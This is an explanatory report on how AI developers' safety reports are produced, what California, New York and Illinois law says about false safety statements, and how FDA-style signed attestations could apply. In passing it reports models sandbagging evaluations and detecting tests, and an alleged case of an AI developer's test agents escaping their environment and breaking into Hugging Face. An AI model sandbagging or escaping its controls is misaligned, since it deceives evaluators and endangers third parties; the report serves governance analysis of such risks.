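# Signed certifications and personal liability for the accuracy of AI safety reports

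## What AI developers report about safety, and who answers for it

In a safety report, the company that built an AI model describes what harm the model could do, how staff tested for that harm, and what safeguards they put in place. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and their main competitors began publishing these reports voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since required parts of this practice by law and banned false statements in this area. In all three states, the company has the legal duty and pays any fine.

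Other fields of law go further and require a named person to sign. The chief executive of a company listed on an American stock exchange must personally certify its financial reports, and a responsible official must sign a drug maker's application to the regulator. A signed statement that a document is accurate, or that the company has met a duty, is called an attestation or certification, and the person who signs it is the signatory.

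### The documents

The most familiar document is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model. Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard description of a model and its test results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template has no dedicated place for safety tests. Developers of the most capable models have added that material themselves.

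California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), created a legal counterpart to the system card, the transparency report. A developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model, which the statute defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report.

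A frontier AI framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and state law obliges the developer to follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Many commitments included phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell later whether a company broke them. A developer can truthfully report that it followed its framework even if the framework required little.

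Anthropic also issues Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, commits the company to one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Each report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, and ends with a judgment on the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

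The last document is a summary of the risks from models that a company uses internally, and the public never sees it. Large developers send one to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 exempts these summaries from public-records requests. They matter because companies use their strongest models internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The paper adds that the state laws leave developers wide discretion over what such a summary contains.

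A safety submission is any report on a model's dangers or safeguards that a developer publishes under a legal duty or sends to an authority. The evaluation report is the part that states how staff tested the model and what they found. A Risk Report that a company publishes voluntarily is not a safety submission, but it becomes one if the company also uses it to meet a legal duty.

### From a test run to a published sentence

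Many safety claims begin as a number that several people influence before anyone outside the company reads it. For example, a developer's framework might promise stronger safeguards once a model can solve 25% of a set of laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons.

The biology team first chooses the test problems, say a hundred. Only the people who wrote or picked them know how well they represent the real work of making a weapon, and whether the hardest ones were left out. Outsiders may learn little of this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what a developer could tell an outside evaluator into three levels of detail, and the size and coverage of the test set do not appear until the second.

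An engineer then sets up the model by wording the instructions, deciding whether the model may search the web or run code, and picking which version to test. Dhar and colleagues report from a review of 68 papers that scores can vary significantly with the prompt alone. The version matters too, because a public model scores nothing on a dangerous request it refuses. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety filters, gives a better idea of what someone could extract after defeating those filters. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial, according to Delaney and colleagues.

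The engineer knows which set-ups the team tried and which scored highest, but may not know whether the model performed at its best. Models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform to hide an ability, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) studies models that recognise when someone is testing them. Nobody on the staff knows about an error that arises this way.

A script, another AI model or experts mark the answers. A script can reject a correct answer because of its format, and a small change in the marking rules can change the mark on every borderline answer. Whoever wrote the rules understands this, but the next person to receive the results mostly sees a column of ones and zeros.

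Two honest analysts can reach very different figures at the aggregation stage. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten chance of solving any given problem on a single attempt. With one attempt per problem, its expected score is 10%. If the analyst allows ten independent attempts per problem and counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The first figure is well below the 25% threshold and the second is far above it. Sample size leaves more room for choice. A score of 20 out of 100 has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so a model that scores below the threshold may belong above it.

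Readers learn what the analyst knows only if the report includes it. When Dhar and colleagues tried to reconstruct the published results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they could not fill in the metric for six of its eleven capability scores, or any safety results.

Next, someone describes the score in writing. They might state the measurement, as in "The model solved 10% of the problems in single attempts," or make a judgment, such as "The model gives a novice no meaningful help," which needs much more than that measurement to support it. A drafter who works from a summary table may never see the 65% figure.

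Under Anthropic's procedure, internal experts write the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually consults trusted outsiders too. Anthropic (2025) showed the draft of its pilot report, including the passages it meant to redact, to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It then edited the draft further in coordination with both.

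Lawyers and security staff decide what to cut from a safety report. They know the company's legal exposure and secrets far better than they know the test, so they can remove a caveat without realizing that a figure depends on it. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

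Outside evaluators' reports are also subject to omissions. METR published its Frontier Risk Report without needing approval from the four developers that had given it access, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) records that some supporting context was left out of the report without each omission being publicly marked.

Release is the last step, and the people with the power to stop a false statement are the furthest from the testing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, receive the report with the internal feedback and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy does not require either of them to sign a statement that the report's facts are accurate. At most other developers, an outsider could not tell who would naturally sign. Stelling and colleagues gave developers' frameworks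 a median score of zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and only Anthropic's described such a post in detail.

### Four kinds of wrong report

A fabricated report contains a result that someone invented or altered, so at least one person knows the report is false. The report in the example would be fabricated if the team never ran the hundred problems, or if it measured 40% and wrote 10%.

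Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published figure is real. The team ran the test both ways, got 10% and 65%, and published only the 10%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of self-reporting, since developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably. Readers cannot detect the omission from the published document, because the missing result exists only in the company's files.

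A report can contain a wrong figure that everyone involved believed. The marking script may have rejected correct answers, for example, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Punishing someone for lying makes no sense in such cases, and much of the argument over signatures is instead about whether someone should have caught the error.

A report can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the developer ran only the single-attempt test and correctly wrote that the model failed nine times in ten. Readers will be reassured unless the report adds that a real attacker can try again. The developer hid no results, but readers are still led to a conclusion that the evidence cannot support. Selective reports usually mislead in the same way, so the two kinds overlap, but an investigator needs the company's files to prove selection and may need only the report itself to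 show that it misleads.

Outsiders have difficulty classifying errors in real safety reports. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, and it downgraded the safety verdict of the February report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Since the filter gap lasted eleven months and was disclosed in August, it must have begun before February. If it made anything in the February report wrong, the kind of error depends on what the people who wrote and approved that report knew about the filters at the time.

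The same difficulty arises in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. Even if the state proves this, it will not have shown whether the people who made those assurances lied or did not know they were false.

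### Who answers in law

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make statements, break the law and be penalized separately from the people who work there. Company liability means that the penalty comes out of the company's funds. Individual liability means that a particular human being pays, loses a right such as the right to run a company, or goes to prison. The same false statement can make both the company and an individual liable.

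The sanction may be civil or criminal. To win a civil penalty, a public authority sues and generally has to show that its version of events is more likely than not. To win a criminal conviction, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the convicted person may go to prison. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only from large developers.

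Individuals can be sued under other laws. The California Attorney General's earlier complaint in *People v. Hyundai* described the state's unfair competition law as reaching "any person" who engages in unfair competition. The state's suit against OpenAI relies on the same law but names no executive. Its defendants are two OpenAI entities and a hundred "Does", placeholders for defendants the state has yet to identify. Seven private suits filed in November 2025 over harm to chatbot users did name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside the company, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Those suits concern the release of a harmful product, though, not the signing of a safety report.

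A company can make a false statement even if none of its employees lied. Suppose an engineer discovers that the script that scores a safety test is faulty and tells her manager, who schedules a rerun. Meanwhile, a drafter in another department copies the old score from a dashboard into the safety report. A lawyer shortens the paragraph, the chief executive approves it, and the company publishes a false figure.

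The company is liable if the law requires only that the statement be false and material, meaning important enough that it could affect the reader's decision. If the law also requires that the speaker knew it was false, a court must decide whose knowledge counts. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew, an approach called collective knowledge. Others look for one person who both contributed to the statement and knew it was false, and in this example there is no such person.

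### Would a named signatory help?

A certification would make a named person answerable for the false figure. The main argument for requiring certification is that this person would then have to check before signing. A chief executive who risks a personal penalty has reason to ask the biology team how many set-ups it tried and whether anyone doubts the score, and the engineer's discovery could reach the chief executive before publication. The main argument against is that people who fear punishment protect themselves, and the easiest protection is often caution and paperwork. The signatory can demand a signed form from every subordinate and let the lawyers replace "10%" with something too vague to be false. Developers would first cut candid passages, such as the counterarguments to their own conclusions that Delaney and colleagues want them to print. The forms could also give false comfort.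 *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of this with documentation in general, because developers may present a complete record as proof of a rigorous test.

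## What current AI laws say about false safety statements

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same words to ban false statements about the dangers of advanced AI. California's ban, in SB 53, came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois bans take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws requires a company officer to sign a safety report, although an earlier California bill would have required this.

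### California's ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 22757.12(e) to the state's Business and Professions Code. The section prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not make such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frontier AI frameworks.

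The clause does not limit "statement" to the documents that SB 53 requires. A developer could therefore break the law with a statement in a blog post, an interview or a letter to a customer. It could also do so in the confidential summaries it sends to the Office of Emergency Services.

The subject matter is much narrower. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

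- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the ban. So would a false claim about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous the model, because the ban covers only frontier models. The definition also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. A developer accused of understating how much its model helps a would-be weapon maker could therefore argue that the model only repeated available information.

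In the biology example, an invented score would plainly be a false statement. Publishing the 10% and leaving out the 65% is a harder case. SB 53 does not separately ban omissions, so the Attorney General would have to argue that the lower figure misleads readers without the higher one. A large developer that published no results would not have made a false statement, but it could face the same maximum fine for failing to summarise its assessments in the transparency report.

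The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless mistake can still be a violation.

This good-faith exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and good faith does not excuse that failure. If a company honestly and reasonably reports that it ran every test its framework requires, then later discovers that it skipped one, it would not be penalised for the report but could still be penalised for skipping the test.

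SB 53 bans false risk statements by every frontier developer, but Section 22757.15 applies the penalty of up to $1 million only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but does not yet have much revenue could therefore avoid the penalty.

The Attorney General might still be able to seek penalties from such a company under the state's unfair competition law, which can treat a breach of another statute as a separate violation and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 supports this argument by leaving remedies under other laws intact, but a court would still have to accept it against a company that the legislature chose not to fine.

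### New York and Illinois

New York adopted California's wording by amending its own law. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before the amendment, developers were not to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review's summary.

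The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with California's clause. This made the ban stricter in some ways. It drops the word "knowingly", so the Attorney General does not have to begin by proving that someone knew the statement was false, and it also covers statements outside the official documents. But the new clause does not mention omissions, and it gives developers the good-faith exception.

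The original Act also protected employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers. The replacement has no such section, so those employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. This weakens enforcement, because an employee may be the only person willing to tell the state that a published figure is wrong.

New York's fines for false safety statements go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers pay them, and only the Attorney General can sue.

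New York treats false information about ownership differently. A large developer must file a disclosure statement that lists its names, offices and main owners, and renew it every two years or when the facts change materially. If the statement contains false information, the state office that administers the Act can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct it, with no good-faith exception. The office must give notice and hold a hearing, but it does not need to go to court.

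The daily penalty adds up to only about $365,000 over a full year, but it gives a developer a reason to fix an error after discovering it. The bans on false safety statements have no equivalent, and none of the three laws expressly requires a developer to correct a transparency report it later finds to be wrong. A developer that repeated the figure after learning of the error would have trouble claiming good faith. One that just left the old report on its website would have a better argument, because it could say the statement was reasonable when made.

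Illinois enacted the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. Section 10(f) of the engrossed text, an official version from before final passage, repeats California's bans and exception. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the same ban and exception in the enacted law, with fines on the same scale as New York's.

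| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False statements about catastrophic risk** | Banned for all frontier developers | Same | Same |
| **False statements about following the framework** | Banned for large frontier developers | Same | Same |
| **Exception** | Good faith and reasonable under the circumstances | Same | Same |
| **Who can be fined** | Large frontier developers | Same | Same |
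| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| **Who can sue for it** | Attorney General only | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Large developers do not have to publish a framework under Illinois law until 2028, but the ban on false statements about a framework has no such delay. The Act defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, so a false statement in 2027 about a framework that a company already publishes under California law could break the Illinois ban.

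The more important difference is that Illinois requires independent safety audits of frontier developers. It is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed text, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with section 10, which includes the ban on false statements. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published.

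That access helps auditors detect selective reporting, because they can search the company's files for results it left out. An auditor who finds an unpublished 65% figure would have grounds to report a material deviation from the law. Whether auditors find such omissions depends largely on how closely they compare public statements with test records, since the Act does not require them to check every figure.

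### The people these laws do name

New York and Illinois both require large developers to name a point of contact and two backups in their ownership disclosures. The point of contact receives inquiries from the authorities but does not vouch for the company's safety reports.

The Illinois audit requirement comes closest to an attestation. The engrossed text requires the audit report to include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit". The signer is therefore an outsider, and no one at the company has to sign its own safety report. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has designated senior people to run them and given those people enough authority. The company has to publish a redacted copy of the audit report, so readers may learn who would be the natural person to sign its safety report if a future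 law required a signature.

California and Illinois also make it harder for officers and directors to remain unaware of a problem. Large developers must give staff who handle serious AI risks an anonymous way to report suspected violations, which could include false statements. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that an officer accused in a report does not receive it. Neither state fines executives for ignoring such a warning, but if directors had read that a test score was wrong, the company would struggle to show that it repeated the score in good faith.

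All three laws define a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and the New York and Illinois definitions of "person" include individuals. The natural reading is still that the company is the developer because it trains the model, and an executive does not become the developer by approving a false statement about it.

New York may have the easiest route to requiring signatures. The office that administers the RAISE Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, can adopt rules to implement the Act, and decides the form of the ownership disclosure. The department already requires the banks and insurers it regulates to file an annual statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. It could propose something similar for AI developers. It is less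 clear whether it can require signatures on safety reports, because the Act authorises additional "reporting or publication requirements" but does not mention certification.

### How California dropped the signed certification

California came close to requiring such a signature in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February. Early drafts required the developer of a covered model to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying with the bill's safety requirements. The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer had to sign. An officer who knowingly signed a false certification would have risked two to four years in prison, California's penalty for perjury, as well as the company's money.

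Opponents warned founders that the bill could send AI developers to jail. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that nobody would go to prison for a good-faith mistake. He was right about perjury, but his reply did not remove the objection, because a safety certification contains judgments as well as facts. An executive might reasonably worry that a prosecutor would later treat a bad judgment as a lie.

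In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the penalty of perjury. The final bill still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance and which materials the officer had reviewed. This design was more thoughtful in one respect, because a reader could have seen whether the officer examined test records or only read a summary.

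Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the signed certification, so the veto does not show that he opposed it.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the signature. An early legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, describes protection for employees who report that a developer has made false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk. The bill then became a broader transparency law.

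Lawmakers strengthened some parts of the bill and weakened others. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft describes a catastrophic-risk threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and audits beginning in 2030. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50, so the ban covered more statements, but it left out the audits. Lawmakers also added the good-faith exception and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. About nineteen months after proposing a senior officer's certification under penalty of perjury, California enacted a fine that only the company pays.

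A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that even the reduced ban would give companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since any statement might turn out to be false or misleading. This is a fair concern about voluntary statements, such as an executive's answers in an interview. It applies less to a large developer's formal reports, which must summarise its risk assessments and their results.

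Smaller frontier developers have to disclose less. Their transparency reports need only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, so they could comply without making any claims about catastrophic risk.

Another Illinois proposal, *SB3444*, would use certification for a much simpler fact. A developer would attest to the Attorney General that it had entered into an agreement that met the bill's conditions. The bill would ban materially false or misleading statements in that certification, as well as omissions of material fact. An official can check the existence and terms of an agreement far more easily than the accuracy of a biological risk assessment. The explicit ban on omissions is also useful because the three enacted bans leave room to argue about whether they cover omissions.

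### A federal proposal and the European fines

Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House in July 2026 (H.R. 9925), would ban knowingly making inaccurate statements or creating false impressions in transparency reports. This is narrower than the state bans because it requires knowledge and covers only those reports. A company that published a wrong score could be liable under SB 53 if its mistake was unreasonable, but it could defend itself under the federal bill by showing that it did not know the score was wrong.

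The reference to false impressions is clearer than anything in the state laws, though. A company that published the 10% and knowingly hid the 65% could hardly defend itself by saying the 10% was real. The bill also deals with auditors' signatures, which are separate from a company officer vouching for the company's own report.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Grounds include intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Article 99 sets a lower ceiling, normally 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for giving such information to national authorities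 or to the bodies that assess high-risk systems. These provisions punish a company for misleading an authority that requested information, so they would not cover a false claim in a blog post. Like the American state laws, they impose the fine on the company.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating the law in connection with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). A watchdog can publish an accusation or send it to the state, but it cannot itself sue for the SB 53 penalty.

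California's own case against OpenAI began with the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on 16 November.

The heading of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the unfair competition law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, which concerns conduct that harms or endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53. The unfair competition claim could still rely on SB 53, since such a claim can rest on a breach of another statute, but the state has chosen to present the case mainly under older and broader laws.

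Those laws have practical advantages for the state. To show a fraudulent practice under the unfair competition law, the state must prove that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI knew its statements were false. SB 53's good-faith exception does not apply. A nuisance claim does not require a false statement. The state is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

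A claim under SB 53 would also have depended on whether OpenAI's alleged assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were statements about managing catastrophic risk. The state could argue that they were, because the listed dangers include a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI could answer that the tests posed no foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state does not have to settle this question under the unfair competition law.

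The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In its case against the company, the state can leave open for now whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. A personal certification would make that difference central, because a person who ignores a warning is in a very different position from one who never notices it.

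California says it has had difficulty getting evidence. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is accurate, the state sued before it had many of the internal records that would show who knew what. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. Later improvements may matter to the court orders the state wants, but they do not answer the allegation that the earlier assurances were misleading.

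Bonta told reporters that the people who create and operate these machines must accept responsibility for their actions, yet the complaint names no individual. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. It accuses both OpenAI and Altman of breaking the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, but brings its claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against OpenAI, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Although the case concerns alleged harm involving ChatGPT users rather than a safety report, it shows that a state can try to hold an executive personally liable under ordinary consumer law without a signed certification. The state then has to prove that the executive took part in the deception or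 had authority over it, using whatever evidence it can obtain from emails, meetings and public remarks.

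## Writing the statement to be signed: the model of drug and device applications

A signature makes a person answerable only for the claims in the signed text, so a law that requires a signature has to word those claims carefully. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with such wording. Companies that want to sell a drug or medical device send the agency evidence from tests they ran or paid for, much as AI developers test their own models. Different people sign for different parts of that evidence, and small differences in wording change what each person has promised.

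### What people sign at the FDA

Form FDA 356h is the cover form for an application to market a drug. In the version reproduced in FDA's *Application to Market a New Drug, Biologic, or an Antibiotic Drug* (2005), the signer states that the data and information "have been reviewed" and are, to the best of the signer's knowledge, "true and accurate". The next line is a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the federal false-statement law.

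The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" qualifies only the claim that the data are true, so the statement is false if nobody reviewed them. But the form does not specify who reviewed the data or how thoroughly, so an executive could sign honestly after a junior colleague had skimmed the file.

The signer also promises that the company will update the application with new safety information that may reasonably affect the warnings on the drug's draft label, and that it will follow the rules on manufacturing, labelling and reporting if the FDA approves the drug. In later instructions, the FDA (2024) asks for the name of a "Responsible Official" who certifies compliance, but lets the applicant's attorney or agent sign. One person can therefore be named as the responsible official while another signs, an ambiguity that an AI rule should avoid.

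Device makers sign a broader statement. Many new devices reach the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the template in FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, signers certify that they believe, to the best of their knowledge, that everything submitted is "truthful and accurate" and that "no material fact has been omitted". The signer must be a responsible person at the firm, not a consultant. The template has no criminal warning, but the false-statement law applies even without one.

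The words "I believe" and "to the best of my knowledge" both protect a signer who knows very little. The FDA reduces this protection for some notifications. When a company compares its device with certain older devices in class III, the highest-risk class, FDA's *Premarket Notification Class III Certification and Summary* requires the signer to certify that they conducted "a reasonable search" for known safety and effectiveness problems. The signer then states that, to the best of their knowledge, the summary of those problems is "complete and accurate". A signer who never searched would be lying about the search, even if the summary were correct.

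FDA has also told device makers not to accept outside laboratories' results blindly. In a notice about fraudulent test data, it acknowledged that a firm may struggle to tell whether a laboratory copied data from an unrelated application, but it still expects firms to notice results that are improbable or impossible on their face.

Form FDA 1572 mostly covers how an investigator will conduct a drug trial. The investigator, usually a doctor who runs the trial at one site, signs the form before joining the trial. The regulation behind the form, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, requires investigators to promise to follow the current protocol (the trial's written plan) and to tell the sponsor before changing it, except in urgent cases such as protecting a patient. It also requires them to promise to report adverse experiences to the sponsor and to make sure that everyone assisting them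 knows these obligations.

These promises have no "best of my knowledge" limit, since investigators control their own conduct. An investigator who meant to follow the protocol but later departed from it has broken a promise but did not sign a false statement. The form warns that wilfully false statements are criminal, and FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2010) adds that the agency can consider a deliberately false statement when deciding whether to disqualify an investigator. Because the investigator signs before the trial produces any data, the form cannot certify the results.

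Laboratory studies, such as tests of a drug's toxicity in animals, follow a different model under 21 CFR Part 58, the FDA's rules on good laboratory practice. One scientist, the study director, is responsible for the whole study and must sign and date the final report. The rules list what the report must contain, but they do not prescribe a statement for the director to sign that the report is true. The required contents include changes to the original protocol, the calculations performed on the data, and any circumstances that may have affected the data's quality.

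Part 58 also requires a quality assurance unit whose members take no part in the study. The unit compares the final report with the raw data, then signs a statement to go in the report. The statement only has to give the dates when the unit inspected the study and reported its findings to management and the study director. Readers learn that someone independent checked the work, but the unit does not certify that the results are correct.

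| Signed text | What the signer asserts | Limit on knowledge | Criminal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form FDA 356h (2005 wording) | Someone reviewed the data; the data are true and accurate; the company will update them | Best of the signer's knowledge, for truth only | Yes |
| Device notification | The submission is truthful and accurate and omits no material fact | Belief, to the best of the signer's knowledge, for everything | None on the template |
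| Form FDA 1572 | The investigator is qualified and will follow the protocol and the rules | None for the promises | Yes |
| Study director's signature | No set sentence; the rules prescribe the report's contents | None | None |
| Quality assurance unit's statement | When the unit inspected the study and reported its findings | None | None |

The warning in FDA's *Exporter's Certification Statement* (2024) includes the maximum penalty, a $250,000 fine and five years in prison. Certificates for ordinary consumer products go further, according to the regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, because the signer acknowledges in the statement that a knowing and wilful material falsehood is a federal crime. That acknowledgment would make it hard for the signer to claim later that they hadn't noticed the warning.

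### Accurate figures and missing ones

The biology test from earlier, with its 25% threshold, shows what the clause on omissions adds. Suppose the model has a 28% chance of solving each of the hundred problems, so its true ability is above the threshold. Any one run still has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring below 25%. If the team runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one score falls below the threshold is about nine in ten.

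The team could publish that one low score and discard the other nine. An executive who certified that the data in the report were "true and accurate" would have a strong defence, since the model did get that score. A prosecutor could argue that a selective report is not accurate, but that would go against the natural meaning of the words. Under the device wording, the questions would be whether the nine missing scores were material and whether the executive knew about them.

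Congress used the same wording in a statute on reprocessed devices, reprinted by CustomsMobile, under which applicants state that "no material fact has been omitted in the report". Form 356h, the cover form for drug applications, has no such clause, but other rules cover much of the same ground. Under the regulation on new drug applications, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Content and format of an NDA*, an application for a new chemical normally includes tables of individual patients' data and the case report forms. Applicants must also describe other relevant safety and effectiveness data they have obtained from any source. A drug company that withholds a trial with unfavorable results therefore breaks the rule on what an application must contain, even though the form has no clause about omissions.

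An AI attestation needs both a clause on omissions and a list of required contents. Without the list, the signatory has to guess which of thousands of facts a regulator might later call material. The clause is still necessary because nobody can anticipate every important fact when writing the list.

### A model attestation for an AI evaluation report

The text below borrows the FDA's most useful wording and adapts it to tests of AI models. It leaves the choice of signatory open.

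> I, [name], am [position] at [company]. This statement concerns the evaluation report [title, date].
>
> 1. The results come from model version [unique identifier], tested with the instructions, tools and safeguards listed in Annex A. The report describes every material difference between this set-up and the model that the company has released or uses internally.
> 2. Annex B lists every run of the reported tests since [date], on this version or an earlier one, with its score. The list includes runs that staff stopped, repeated or discarded. The report and its annexes omit no material result.
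> 3. Staff ran and scored the tests according to the written plan in Annex C, which they completed before the first run. The report gives every departure from the plan and the reason for it.
> 4. The report states every material weakness in the tests that I know of or that the people who ran them reported to me.
> 5. The report labels each conclusion that goes beyond the measurements as a judgment, names the person who made it, and gives the main evidence for and against it. I know of no material evidence against any of these judgments that the report omits.
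> 6. If the company learns that the report or this statement was materially wrong, it will publish a signed correction within 15 days, giving the reason for the change.
>
> I make claims 1 to 3 to the best of my knowledge, after the inquiries described in Annex D. I understand that a knowingly false statement may lead to [penalty] under [law].

The claim about the model version would catch a developer that tested one model and released another. A team might test a version in March, train it for two more months, and publish the March score with the June release. Or it might present a low score from the filtered public version as evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability. The identifier should point to one exact set of weights, the numbers that training produces, because a product name can cover several versions.

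Claim 2 targets selective reporting. In the example with ten runs, the annex would have to show all ten scores. An investigator could compare the annex with the company's computer logs, which is much easier than proving that an executive meant to mislead. A rough parallel is the FDA's Form 3674, on which applicants certify that they have met the legal requirements for registering clinical trials and reporting results. The statute, as quoted in FDA guidance, requires the trials' registration numbers where available, so officials can look for a trial that the application does not mention.

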